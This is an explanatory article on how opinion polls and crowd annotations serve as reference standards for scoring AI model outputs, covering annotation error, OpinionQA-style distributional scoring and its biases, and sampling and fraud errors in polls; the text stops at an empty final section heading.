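# Opinion polls and crowd labels as reference standards for judging AI model outputs

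## What a reference standard is, and why polls and crowds supply one

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a reference standard is what an evaluator scores a model's output against. For an arithmetic problem, the standard is the known solution. Many outputs, such as a summary of a news story or a judgment that a comment is insulting, have no known solution, so evaluators ask people. Because experts are scarce and expensive, these people are often respondents to an opinion poll or crowd annotators, non-experts who label or rate items for small payments on an online platform.

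*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines a clinical reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. It reserves "gold standard" for a method free of error. AI researchers use "gold label" more loosely, for the single label each item has in the answer key they use to compute accuracy. A gold label may be wrong, and the ground truth, the true value it should record, may be unknown or disputed. Some items may have no true value.

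### One answer, three scores

Suppose someone asks a language model how likely AI is to make humans more productive over the next 20 years, and the model answers "very likely". Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, reports that 74% of AI experts thought this outcome was extremely or very likely, compared with 17% of US adults. The figure for US adults comes from a survey of 5,410 people in August 2024.

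An evaluator would count the model right if the answer key follows the majority of the experts, and wrong if it follows the majority of the public. If five annotators were asked whether the answer is a good one and three said yes, the model would be right by majority vote, but an evaluator who reported the share in favour would give it 60%. The model's two-word answer is the same in every case, and nobody can check the forecast before the 2040s.

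The same thing happens in real datasets. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, examined a benchmark in six languages that tests whether a system can find personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. Nearly every text had two independent sets of human labels, A and B. A production pipeline had turned these into an official answer key, and expert reviewers had labelled a sample again from scratch. They scored A and B against both keys as if they were the outputs of two competing systems, using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A scored 91.6 against the official key and 86.7 against the reviewers' key; B scored 88.8 and 86.8. A's lead of almost three points disappeared under the reviewers' key because the official key was partly a copy of A. Where A and B disagreed and there was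 no third labelling, the pipeline had kept A's version 98.7% of the time. Both sets of labels came from humans, and how much the scores of AI models would change is an open question.

In one medical experiment, the choice of reference standard affected the conclusion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with help from a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. Measured against the labels in the public repository that supplied the X-rays, AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two radiology residents then regraded the images. They gave 23 of the 50 a grade too uncertain to call either way. Measured against their grades for the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI help,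 which was not statistically significant.

Part of that difference may come from having fewer images. Part may also come from the classifier's training on repository labels, because a student who followed it into one of the repository's mistakes was marked correct. The panel's verdicts were uncertain too, since its three readers agreed only weakly on which knees were diseased before they met to discuss the images (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce). A student who called all 27 remaining images diseased would have scored 77.8%, because the panel judged that 21 of them showed disease.

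### Four targets

A score of this kind could measure what is true, what experts judge, what people believe or what people like. These can easily differ, so the same score can be an excellent measure of one and a poor measure of another.

A poll measures belief directly because respondents report their own views on the day. It can also measure liking directly, when it asks people what they prefer. Pew's 17% is the right reference for a model estimating what share of US adults think AI very likely to raise productivity, allowing for survey error. If the model must instead say whether AI will raise productivity, that figure is only a proxy for the answer. The experts' 74% is also a proxy, although there may be better reasons to trust it.

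What a crowd label measures depends on the question the annotators were asked. Annotators who pick the better of two chatbot replies give direct evidence of what they like, while annotators who rate a politician's statement as true give direct evidence of what they believe. An evaluator who copies "true" into the answer key is using that belief as a stand-in for the truth. Sometimes this does little harm. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, found that crowd workers' ratings of overall truthfulness tended to rise with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. On other material it does matter. SummEval is a collection of machine-written summaries with quality ratings from experts and from crowd workers, and the two sets of ratings are only weakly associated. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) held the model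 outputs fixed and found that a model's apparent alignment with human judgement on SummEval depends on which group supplies the reference.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the concept the evaluator wants to measure. Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, but evaluators often treat it as evidence of validity too.

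In an invented example, five annotators label ten claims about the economy as true or false. Three of the claims have the form "inflation fell from 8% to 3%, so prices came down". These are false, because prices are still rising at 3% inflation, but all five annotators label them true. They label the other seven correctly. The annotators agree perfectly, and they would give the same labels a month later, yet an answer key made from their labels is wrong on three of the ten claims. A model that labels all ten claims correctly scores 70% against this key, while a model that repeats the annotators' mistake scores 100%.

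More annotators of the same kind would not have helped, and a model of measurement error from survey research and psychological testing makes it plain why. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt it to labelling. They write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here μ is the true label, β is the error caused by a hard or misleading item, ρ is the annotator's own persistent error (from a lack of medical knowledge, for instance), and σ is temporary noise such as fatigue. Averaging the labels of many annotators shrinks σ towards zero, and ρ too if the annotators err in different directions. Averaging doesn't remove β, because it is the same for everyone who labels the item. In the inflation example, the error is either β or a ρ that the whole group shares, so a hundred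 such annotators would produce the same key as five. For value-laden tasks such as detecting hate speech, Chew and colleagues also offer a version in which the true label can differ between annotators.

In practice, researchers still rely on agreement between annotators to judge the quality of labels. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of the interviewees who managed annotators calculated agreement and tried to get it high, partly because third parties would not otherwise accept the labels as valid, though several conceded that high agreement need not mean correct labels. Agreement is easier to check than correctness because it requires only a second label for each item, and anyone who already knew the correct label for every item would not need annotators.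 Researchers rarely report even whether the same annotator gives the same label when asked twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that do, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computational linguistics.

### From a concept to a measurement

Social scientists have long had a procedure for measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt that procedure to generative AI and work through the example of measuring how much text in a model's output demeans social groups.

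1. *Systematization* narrows the loose idea to an explicit definition that connects it to something observable. The evaluators choose which groups to cover, list the linguistic patterns that count (equating a group with an animal or a disease, for instance) and decide to add up the occurrences.
2. *Operationalization* builds the instrument. It includes the choice of annotators, the guidelines with their examples and counterexamples, the pilot studies and the rule for combining labels.
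3. *Application* runs the instrument on a sample of outputs.
4. *Interrogation* looks for reasons to distrust the result. A colleague may notice that the list of patterns leaves out slurs. Disabled people may object that it leaves out calling them "inspirational". The measurements should resemble those from another validated measure of demeaning text, and they should not simply track hostile text in general.

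A poll goes through the same steps, with the wording of the question as part of its instrument. Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from the loose idea straight to the instrument. They point to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Both relied on crowdworkers and a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalization about a group counts as one. Workers who decide differently are measuring different concepts, and the vote count does not show which concept the answer key reflects.

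When labels look wrong, the right remedy depends on the cause, and Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes. The table applies them to an invented case in which annotators must decide whether the online comment "Nice work, genius" is insulting.

| Source | What has gone wrong | In the example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | The guidelines count sarcasm as insulting, but a tired annotator sees "nice" and marks the comment friendly | Retrain, give feedback, remove annotators |
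| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | The guidelines never mention sarcasm | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Impossibility | The item itself holds too little information | The comment appears without its thread, so it could be sincere praise | Reprocess the data or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs or assumptions | Everyone hears the sarcasm, but they differ on whether mild mockery is an insult | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
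| Identity | The annotator is not from the intended group | The evaluator wants human reactions, and a worker has pasted the comment into a chatbot | Remove annotators |

A split vote looks much the same in the data whether it comes from careless annotators or from guidelines that don't cover sarcasm. Managers often assume carelessness. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting large numbers of annotators and refusing to pay them, which doesn't fix unclear instructions. They recommend asking annotators again later, to help tell ambiguity from subjectivity, and adding a "cannot label" option, to help tell ambiguity from impossibility. When the judgment is subjective, better instructions can get everyone to apply the same definition of an insult, but someone still has to choose that definition.

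### How crowds and polls became standards

Building the large language datasets of the 1990s and early 2000s took a lot of expert time and money. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether strangers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, could do this work instead. They chose five tasks that already had expert labels, including rating the emotions in news headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They collected ten labels per item, 21,690 in all, for $25.82, or about a tenth of a cent each.

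On the headlines, individual non-experts agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, but averages of several non-experts' ratings did much better. It took four non-experts, on average, to match one expert, though the number ranged from two for anger to nine for surprise, and for fear even ten were not enough. In another task, workers had to pick the sense of the word "president" in 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the expert key on only one passage, where the key wrongly labelled the Egyptian president as the head of a company and the workers chose the correct sense by nine votes to one.

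Later uses of crowd labels went beyond what these results cover. Snow and colleagues chose tasks they thought natural and learnable for non-experts, restricted the answers to multiple choice or numbers, and had expert labels to check against. In 2008 they already listed studies that had skipped this check, including one that used crowd-written paraphrases as the gold standard for testing a program.

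Evaluators turned to opinion surveys in 2023, when Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and released OpinionQA, a dataset for comparing a model's answers with those of survey respondents. Evaluators still use it. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) draws on a pool of 3,041 older survey items, some from OpinionQA, and adds 250 questions from polls fielded in October and early November 2026.

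Much of the appeal of polls and crowds is their low cost. Seven of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that limits on money or time kept them from using experts regularly. Wallach and colleagues write that crowdworkers are likely the most cost-effective annotators but may need more training. Published polls cost the evaluator even less because the pollster has already paid for the fieldwork, and they come with thousands of ready-made questions.

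Pollsters also claim that their results represent a population. Pew Research Center recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses and states that its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults "represents the views of the full U.S. adult population". Mechanical Turk offers no such sample. Its workers choose their own tasks, and Snow and colleagues observed that a fairly small number of them usually do a large portion of the work. On a contested question, the majority label therefore shows only what most of the workers who chose the task answered.

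## Scoring a model against opinion polls

A poll reports how many people chose each answer, which is more than a majority label records. To use this information, an evaluator needs the model's own share for each answer and a way to measure the difference between the two sets of shares. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provided both, and much of the later work either reuses its method or criticizes it.

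### How OpinionQA works

To build the OpinionQA dataset, researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of US adults, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. For each question, they computed the share of respondents who chose each answer, both overall and within 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. They used Pew's weights to adjust these shares. For example, if young adults are underrepresented in a sample, weighting makes each young respondent count for more.

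To get its distribution, they gave the model the question with lettered options and read off the probability it assigned to each letter coming next. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100%, ignoring anything else the model might have written. One of their examples asks how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, with a prompt that steers an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, towards a Democrat's answers. The log probabilities for the four answers are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8, which give 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount" and almost nothing for the other two. They compared refusals separately.

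The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance (WD), also known as the earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of places it moves along the scale. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey answers usually have an order. If the whole public answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that ignores order would give both models the same distance.

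With *N* answers, the most work possible is to move everything from one end to the other, a distance of *N* − 1 places. The score for one question is therefore

$$1 - \frac{WD}{N - 1}$$

and the model's overall score is the average over all the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

### Reading the number

Suppose a question has four ordered answers and the public splits 40/30/20/10. To match a model that always picks the second answer, the 40% and the 20% must each move one place, and the 10% must move two. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73. The table shows some other models.

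| The model's answers | WD | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly, 25/25/25/25 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always the second answer | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always the first answer, the public's favourite | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| The public's split reversed, 10/20/30/40 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the fourth answer | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The model that spreads its answers evenly gets the best score in the table, and it could do so without reading the question. A model that exactly reverses the public's opinions scores 0.67, the same as one that always gives the public's most popular answer. No model can score below 0.33 here, so 0.67 is the middle of the possible range. A score of 0.8 on a real survey means little until the evaluator calculates what an even spread would have scored on the same questions.

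Individual people would also score badly. If each member of this public took the test alone and always gave the same answer, their average score would be 0.64. The formula rewards the spread of answers found in a population, and a person with a settled opinion gives only one answer.

The formula also assumes that the answers have an order. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber estimate in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) that only about 40% of OpinionQA's answer sets are clearly ordered. The rest are loosely ordered or unordered categories. If the four answers in the example were unordered, an evaluator could just as well list them so that the public's split reads 40/20/10/30. The model that always picks the 30% answer would then score 0.43 instead of 0.73, even though its answer and the public's opinions were the same.

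### What the first study found

Santurkar and colleagues scored nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. Because a score alone is hard to interpret, they compared the models with 60 demographic groups. Every group resembled the US public more closely than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

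Some of the models had further training on human feedback, which is meant to bring their replies closer to what people want. OpenAI's newer models of this kind were less representative of the public than its older ones. Models without feedback training came closest to the views of people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the second group resembles the crowd workers who had supplied OpenAI's feedback, many of whom were young graduates and almost none of whom were over 65. The resemblance suggests that the workers may have caused the shift, but the researchers did not test this.

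One model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It put more than 99% on approval of Joe Biden, though actual Democrats were far more divided. Comparing only the most likely answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers modestly closer to that group's, but the groups it had matched poorly at the start still lagged behind the others.

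Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". No model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and a model that matched a group perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices. In their view, a low score is a reason to look more closely at a model's answers, and a developer may then decide that nothing needs fixing.

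Later experiments give practical reasons for the same caution. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with 63 demographic profiles from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of beliefs in dozens of countries. They then retrained a Polish model, Bielik, on the five profiles it matched worst. Its match with all five improved, and the measured misalignment fell by 16.8%, but its worst matches shifted from American profiles to elderly Chinese ones. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that models trained to match human answers could also do so on new questions in the same domain, but could lose unrelated abilities such as creativity.

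### Comparisons between countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They replaced the Wasserstein distance with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which treats answers as unordered categories, and subtracted it from 1 to get a similarity score. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, gave answers most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked the questions in Russian, the model's answers were no closer to Russian opinion than to American opinion.

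Naming a country in the prompt had a larger effect, but the result was not always accurate. One question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians call it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. By default, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, that rose to 73.9%, and "acceptable" got 0.5%. Averaged over all the questions, the same instruction moved the model's answers closer to those of the countries named, so a model can improve on average and still greatly exaggerate a country's views on a particular question.

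An average over topics can also hide gaps. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) applied the OpinionQA method to Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models it tested generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities.

Durmus and colleagues warn that survey designers wrote these questions for people, which limits their validity as a measure of models. The experiments below support this. Most of them used small or older models, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current systems. The poll results also contain errors, which the next section covers.

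### Which groups a model seems to match

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, varying the order of the answers. All the models had a substantial bias linked to the letter "A". In their illustration, a model is asked whether a person has given birth in the past year. Its probability of answering "yes" is 88% when "yes" is option A and 16% when "no" is option A. The average over the two orders is 52%, although most people in the census data answer "no".

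When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over answer orders, models without instruction training were close to an even split on nearly every question. Instruction-trained models varied more, but they were still closer to an even split than to the US population. Even the GPT-4 model that came nearest to human answers was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

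A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options will resemble groups that are evenly divided. This may explain part of what Santurkar and colleagues found. In the Pew data, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics are the most evenly divided groups in their categories, and the models without feedback training matched these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models matched poorly, are the least evenly divided. If evenness explains the ranking, the ranking reflects how divided each group is and gives little information about the models or their training data.

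Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. This matters because census questions may be a poor test for a model, which has no household to report on. Santurkar and colleagues reported that their results held when they shuffled the answer order, but this doesn't rule out evenness as an explanation, because the link with evenness appears with or without shuffling. Evenness can't directly explain the results of a model like text-davinci-003, which puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and label biases could cause the liberal shift in such models.

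The same effect can produce odd results in cross-country rankings. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their World Values Survey answers matched those of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model that saw almost no Mongolian text in training. Mongolia came second. Mongolian respondents' opinions are nearly evenly split, so the country also scores well against a model that spreads its answers evenly. Liu and colleagues don't rule out a real similarity, but a high score is consistent with either explanation.

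### Wording and answer format

Shuffling the answers can cancel an order bias, but the evaluator still has to choose the wording and the format. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested the effect of both using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire in which respondents must agree or disagree with 62 propositions. The test has the same multiple-choice form as a poll, though it is not one. Small changes in wording reversed some answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts" and disagreed when prompted for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions.

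Removing the instruction to choose an option had a still larger effect. Three of the four GPT models then never picked one. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies from all ten models in the experiment that did not pick an option. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. OpinionQA would miss most of this because it uses only the probabilities of the option letters. By that measure, Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2%.

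Röttger and colleagues also asked two models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model moved the other way on any proposition. This looks more like a bias towards "agree" in multiple choice, or towards "disagree" in free text, than a change of political opinion. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice results could not detect the shift.

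Question format can even change which model appears closest to the public. Merzlyakova and colleagues put 158 of OpinionQA's questions about gender to three small models as multiple choice, as statements to rate on an agreement scale, and as open questions. Mistral 7B was the closest of the three to the public on multiple choice and open questions but the furthest away on agreement scales. Gemma 12B showed the reverse. Part of this difference comes from the calculation, because a model rates each answer separately on the scales, and turning those ratings into a distribution brings all three models closer to the public. A ranking of models by their closeness to public opinion should therefore state the format.

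### Decoding, and how the answers fit together

Many evaluators let the model write out its answers instead of reading its probabilities, and must then choose how it picks each word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, so it gives the same answer every time, while answers vary between runs with sampling, which draws words at random according to their probabilities.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the answers of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to those of people in different countries on 143 questions from the World Values Survey. It measured distance as the squared difference between the model's average answer and a country's average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the questions. When Mistral 7B reasoned before answering, its distance from US respondents was 0.022 with sampling but 0.188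 with greedy decoding.

For scale, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran, the most distant pair in the comparison, are 0.069 apart. Depending on the decoding method, the same model with the same prompt is either about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another, or more than twice as far from them as Germans are from Iranians. With sampling, the estimate took about 100 runs to stabilize, but most earlier studies had used one to ten.

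Sampling gave the better match on single questions, but the models' answers were not correlated with one another in the way people's answers are. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický computed the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across runs for models, and measured the distance between the two tables of correlations. The distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For Mistral in its best setup, which scored 0.022, the distance from US respondents was 1.62.

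Mistral's answers were also much more strongly correlated overall than people's, so each one told you more about the rest. Part of the reason may be that it answered the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, with its earlier answers in view. But people also remember what they have just said in an interview, and their answers are much less tightly linked. A score that takes questions one at a time, as OpinionQA's does, can't detect the problem. This is serious for researchers who want to simulate voters, because a simulated public could have the right share of supporters for each policy even if every simulated voter had the wrong combination of opinions.

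### Stated percentages and answer probabilities

An evaluator can also ask the model to write down what percentage of people would choose each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares this method with reading the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. In its first test, the prompt told the model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probability of answering "heads" should have matched the stated frequency but was often far off, while the percentages it wrote down were close. Reading the letter probabilities can therefore misstate a distribution even when the prompt provides it.

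On real survey questions and book preferences, the researchers measured the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match that of a demographic group. For GPT-4, the share was 0.550 when they read the probabilities it gave to the answer letters and 0.229 when it wrote percentages. A model that ignored the question and spread its answers evenly would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 looks worse than that model by the first method and clearly better by the second.

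The two methods can also rank different answers first. Liu and colleagues asked three models to predict how people in particular countries answered the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest probability. The stated percentages got better OpinionQA-style scores (0.84 to 0.88, against 0.77 to 0.80), but a model that always picks its most probable answer would not give some of the answers it had assigned the highest percentage.

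Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions. Averaged over six models and three datasets, it raised agreement with the model's most probable answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but also increased the distance from human opinion from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture is a useful compromise for simulating respondents, but evaluators still have to decide whether they are measuring the model's estimate of other people's opinions or its own answers.

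### Predicting opinion and expressing it

A poll result, such as Pew's 17% on AI and productivity, is a fair standard for a model that predicts what people say. When a user asks the same model whether guns cause violence, its answer is a judgement. A poll can show how many people share that judgement, but the judgement isn't wrong just because few people do. Whether agreeing with the public makes a model politically neutral is a separate dispute.

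Many prompts fall between these two tasks. "How would someone from Russia answer?" sounds like a request for a prediction, but the model must pick one option, and the best single guess is the most common answer. A model that knew Russian opinion perfectly could reasonably put all its probability on that answer. In the four-answer example, it would then score 0.67, lower than a model that spread its probability evenly. An evaluator who wants to test whether a model knows the whole split should ask it what percentage of people chose each answer.

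Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o mini to predict survey answers. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 Americans, and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which made 1,680 distributions to predict. For each distribution, the model answered 20 times as a member of the group and, separately, estimated the group's percentages once. The estimated percentages were closer to the real distribution in 77.3% of cases. When the model answered as individuals, it often gave the same answer all 20 times, so its simulated groups had far too little disagreement. This uniformity helped only where the real group was nearly unanimous. The survey data came out before the model's training cutoff,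 so its training data may have included some of the results.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar result for most general-purpose models, which matched human distributions more closely when they stated the percentages than when evaluators sampled their answers. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated percentages. The better method therefore depends on the model, and comparing one model's stated percentages with another's sampled answers would be unfair.

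Even a fair standard needs a baseline to compare the model's score with. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished experiment from 2010 in which Koreans chose instant noodles under 12 promotions, so the models are unlikely to have seen the results. Several models predicted the choice of brand well, but no model predicted the number of packets better than a baseline that gave the overall human distribution for every promotion. The baseline's Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.641, and the best model's was 1.467. Some models came close to the average number of packets but got the spread badly wrong.

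To test the opinions a model itself expresses, Röttger and colleagues recommend testing the kind of use that prompted the concern, varying the wording, and limiting the conclusion to that setting. For example, someone worried about political slant in a writing assistant would ask it for essays on gun control in a dozen phrasings and count how often it takes each position. A poll could then show how common each position is among the public. The conclusion would cover only essays on gun control, and the evaluator would need further tests to describe the model's politics in general.

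## Errors in the polls themselves

Pollsters estimate the public's split of answers from a limited number of respondents, who answer one wording of a question on one date and may never have thought about the subject before. Each of these limitations can shift the published figure. The comparisons in the last section treat the split as known, so an evaluator who scores a model against the published figure will count the shift as the model's error.

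### Sampling error and the highest possible score

Two pollsters who each interview 1,000 randomly chosen people will get slightly different results. The margin of error describes how large such differences tend to be. If a share *p* of the population holds an opinion and *n* people respond, then in 95 samples out of 100 the poll's figure will fall within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true share. For an evenly divided population, this is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and 9.8 points with 100. A national poll of 1,000 people is therefore a rough guide to the views of any group that makes up a tenth of the sample.

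The simple formula for the margin of error assumes that every respondent counts equally, so weighting usually widens the margin. Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* gives a margin of ±3.7 points for 1,012 voters, which is the precision of an unweighted random sample of about 700. Clarity (2026) gives ±3.1 points for 1,000 respondents, which is the figure from the simple formula, although Clarity weighted the answers and found its respondents through online panels.

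Sampling error can change an answer key built from majorities. If the population splits 52% to 48%, a random sample of 1,000 people will show the wrong majority about one time in ten. A sample of 100 will show the wrong majority or a tie more than a third of the time.

Sampling error also lowers the score of a perfect model. Suppose a model gives exactly the public's 40/30/20/10 split in the earlier four-answer example. Its average OpinionQA score would be about 0.99 against random samples of 1,000 people and 0.97 against samples of 100. Averaging over more questions doesn't remove the shortfall, because distances can't be negative, so the errors don't cancel. A model that matched every demographic group's opinions equally well would still score slightly lower on the smaller groups.

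An evaluator who has the individual responses can estimate this ceiling by splitting the sample:

1. Divide the respondents at random into two halves and compute the distribution of answers in each.
2. Score one half against the other as if it were a model.
3. Repeat with many random splits and average the scores.
4. Halve the shortfall from 1.

The last step is necessary because the two halves differ from each other about twice as much as a perfect model would differ from the whole poll. Each half has half as many people, which multiplies its error by √2, and comparing two halves combines two such errors, which multiplies the difference by √2 again. In the example with 1,000 respondents, the halves score about 0.98 against each other, so the ceiling is about 0.99. A model that scores clearly above the ceiling may have seen the published results in training, since even perfect knowledge of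 the population would not produce such a score.

Both halves answered the same question and came from the same source, so this method can't detect any of the errors below.

### Who answers

Pollsters recruit online respondents in two main ways. They build probability-based panels by drawing home addresses or phone numbers at random and inviting the people they reach. People sign up for opt-in panels on their own, often through an advertisement that offers a reward.

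In 2021, researchers gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in panels, with about 5,000 people per panel, and compared the results with 28 figures from government surveys and records, such as smoking rates. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in ones. Among people aged 18 to 29, for whom 25 of the comparisons were possible, the average error was 3.6 points for the probability-based panels and 11.2 for the opt-in ones.

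Much of the opt-in error seems to come from bogus respondents, who rush through surveys to collect the rewards and tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) gives Pew's latest figures, from an opt-in survey of 11,114 people in November 2024. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such trap questions. Seven percent of all respondents, and 10% of those who gave their age as 18 to 29, answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. Mercer doesn't attribute the higher rate to young people themselves, because many bogus respondents probably lie about their age to qualify for more surveys.

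These respondents distort rare opinions most. If 10% of a sample says "yes" to everything, a belief that nobody holds will appear to have 10% support, while one that half the population holds will rise only to 55%. In one opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, 20% of respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Keeter, 2024) describes Pew's attempt to repeat the finding with a random sample. In that sample, 3% of young Americans agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, according to Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*. If an evaluator reduces the question to "agree" or "not agree", a model that answers 3% scores 0.83 against the opt-in poll, while a model that repeats the mistaken 20% scores 1.

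Polls can show a false trend in the same way. In April 2025, the Bible Society used YouGov polls to report that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* recounts that the society withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent answers in the 2024 data. A random-sample survey of Britain had shown the share of churchgoing Christians falling from 12% to 9% over the same years. For about a year, an evaluator relying on the report could have marked a model wrong for correctly denying that churchgoing had risen.

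Random selection has its own weakness, because most of the people selected don't take part. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, put current response rates for rigorous US surveys at about 1.6% to 3.4%. They cite an analysis of polls from the last two months of the 2020 presidential campaign in which all 81 probability-based samples overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. They also object that Pew's 2021 comparison used opt-in samples with simple quotas when better methods exist. They work for a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample, but this objection is fair, because Pew's figures describe ordinary opt-in samples and a carefully built one may do better.

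The risk from bogus respondents depends on the dataset and the question. They should have little effect on OpinionQA, because it uses Pew's randomly recruited panel. The Cooperative Election Study, which Gong and colleagues used to test predictions for 20 demographic groups, draws largely on opt-in respondents. Such a sample may be adequate for measuring a common opinion among all adults, but estimates for small groups and rare beliefs need more caution.

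### Answers written by AI

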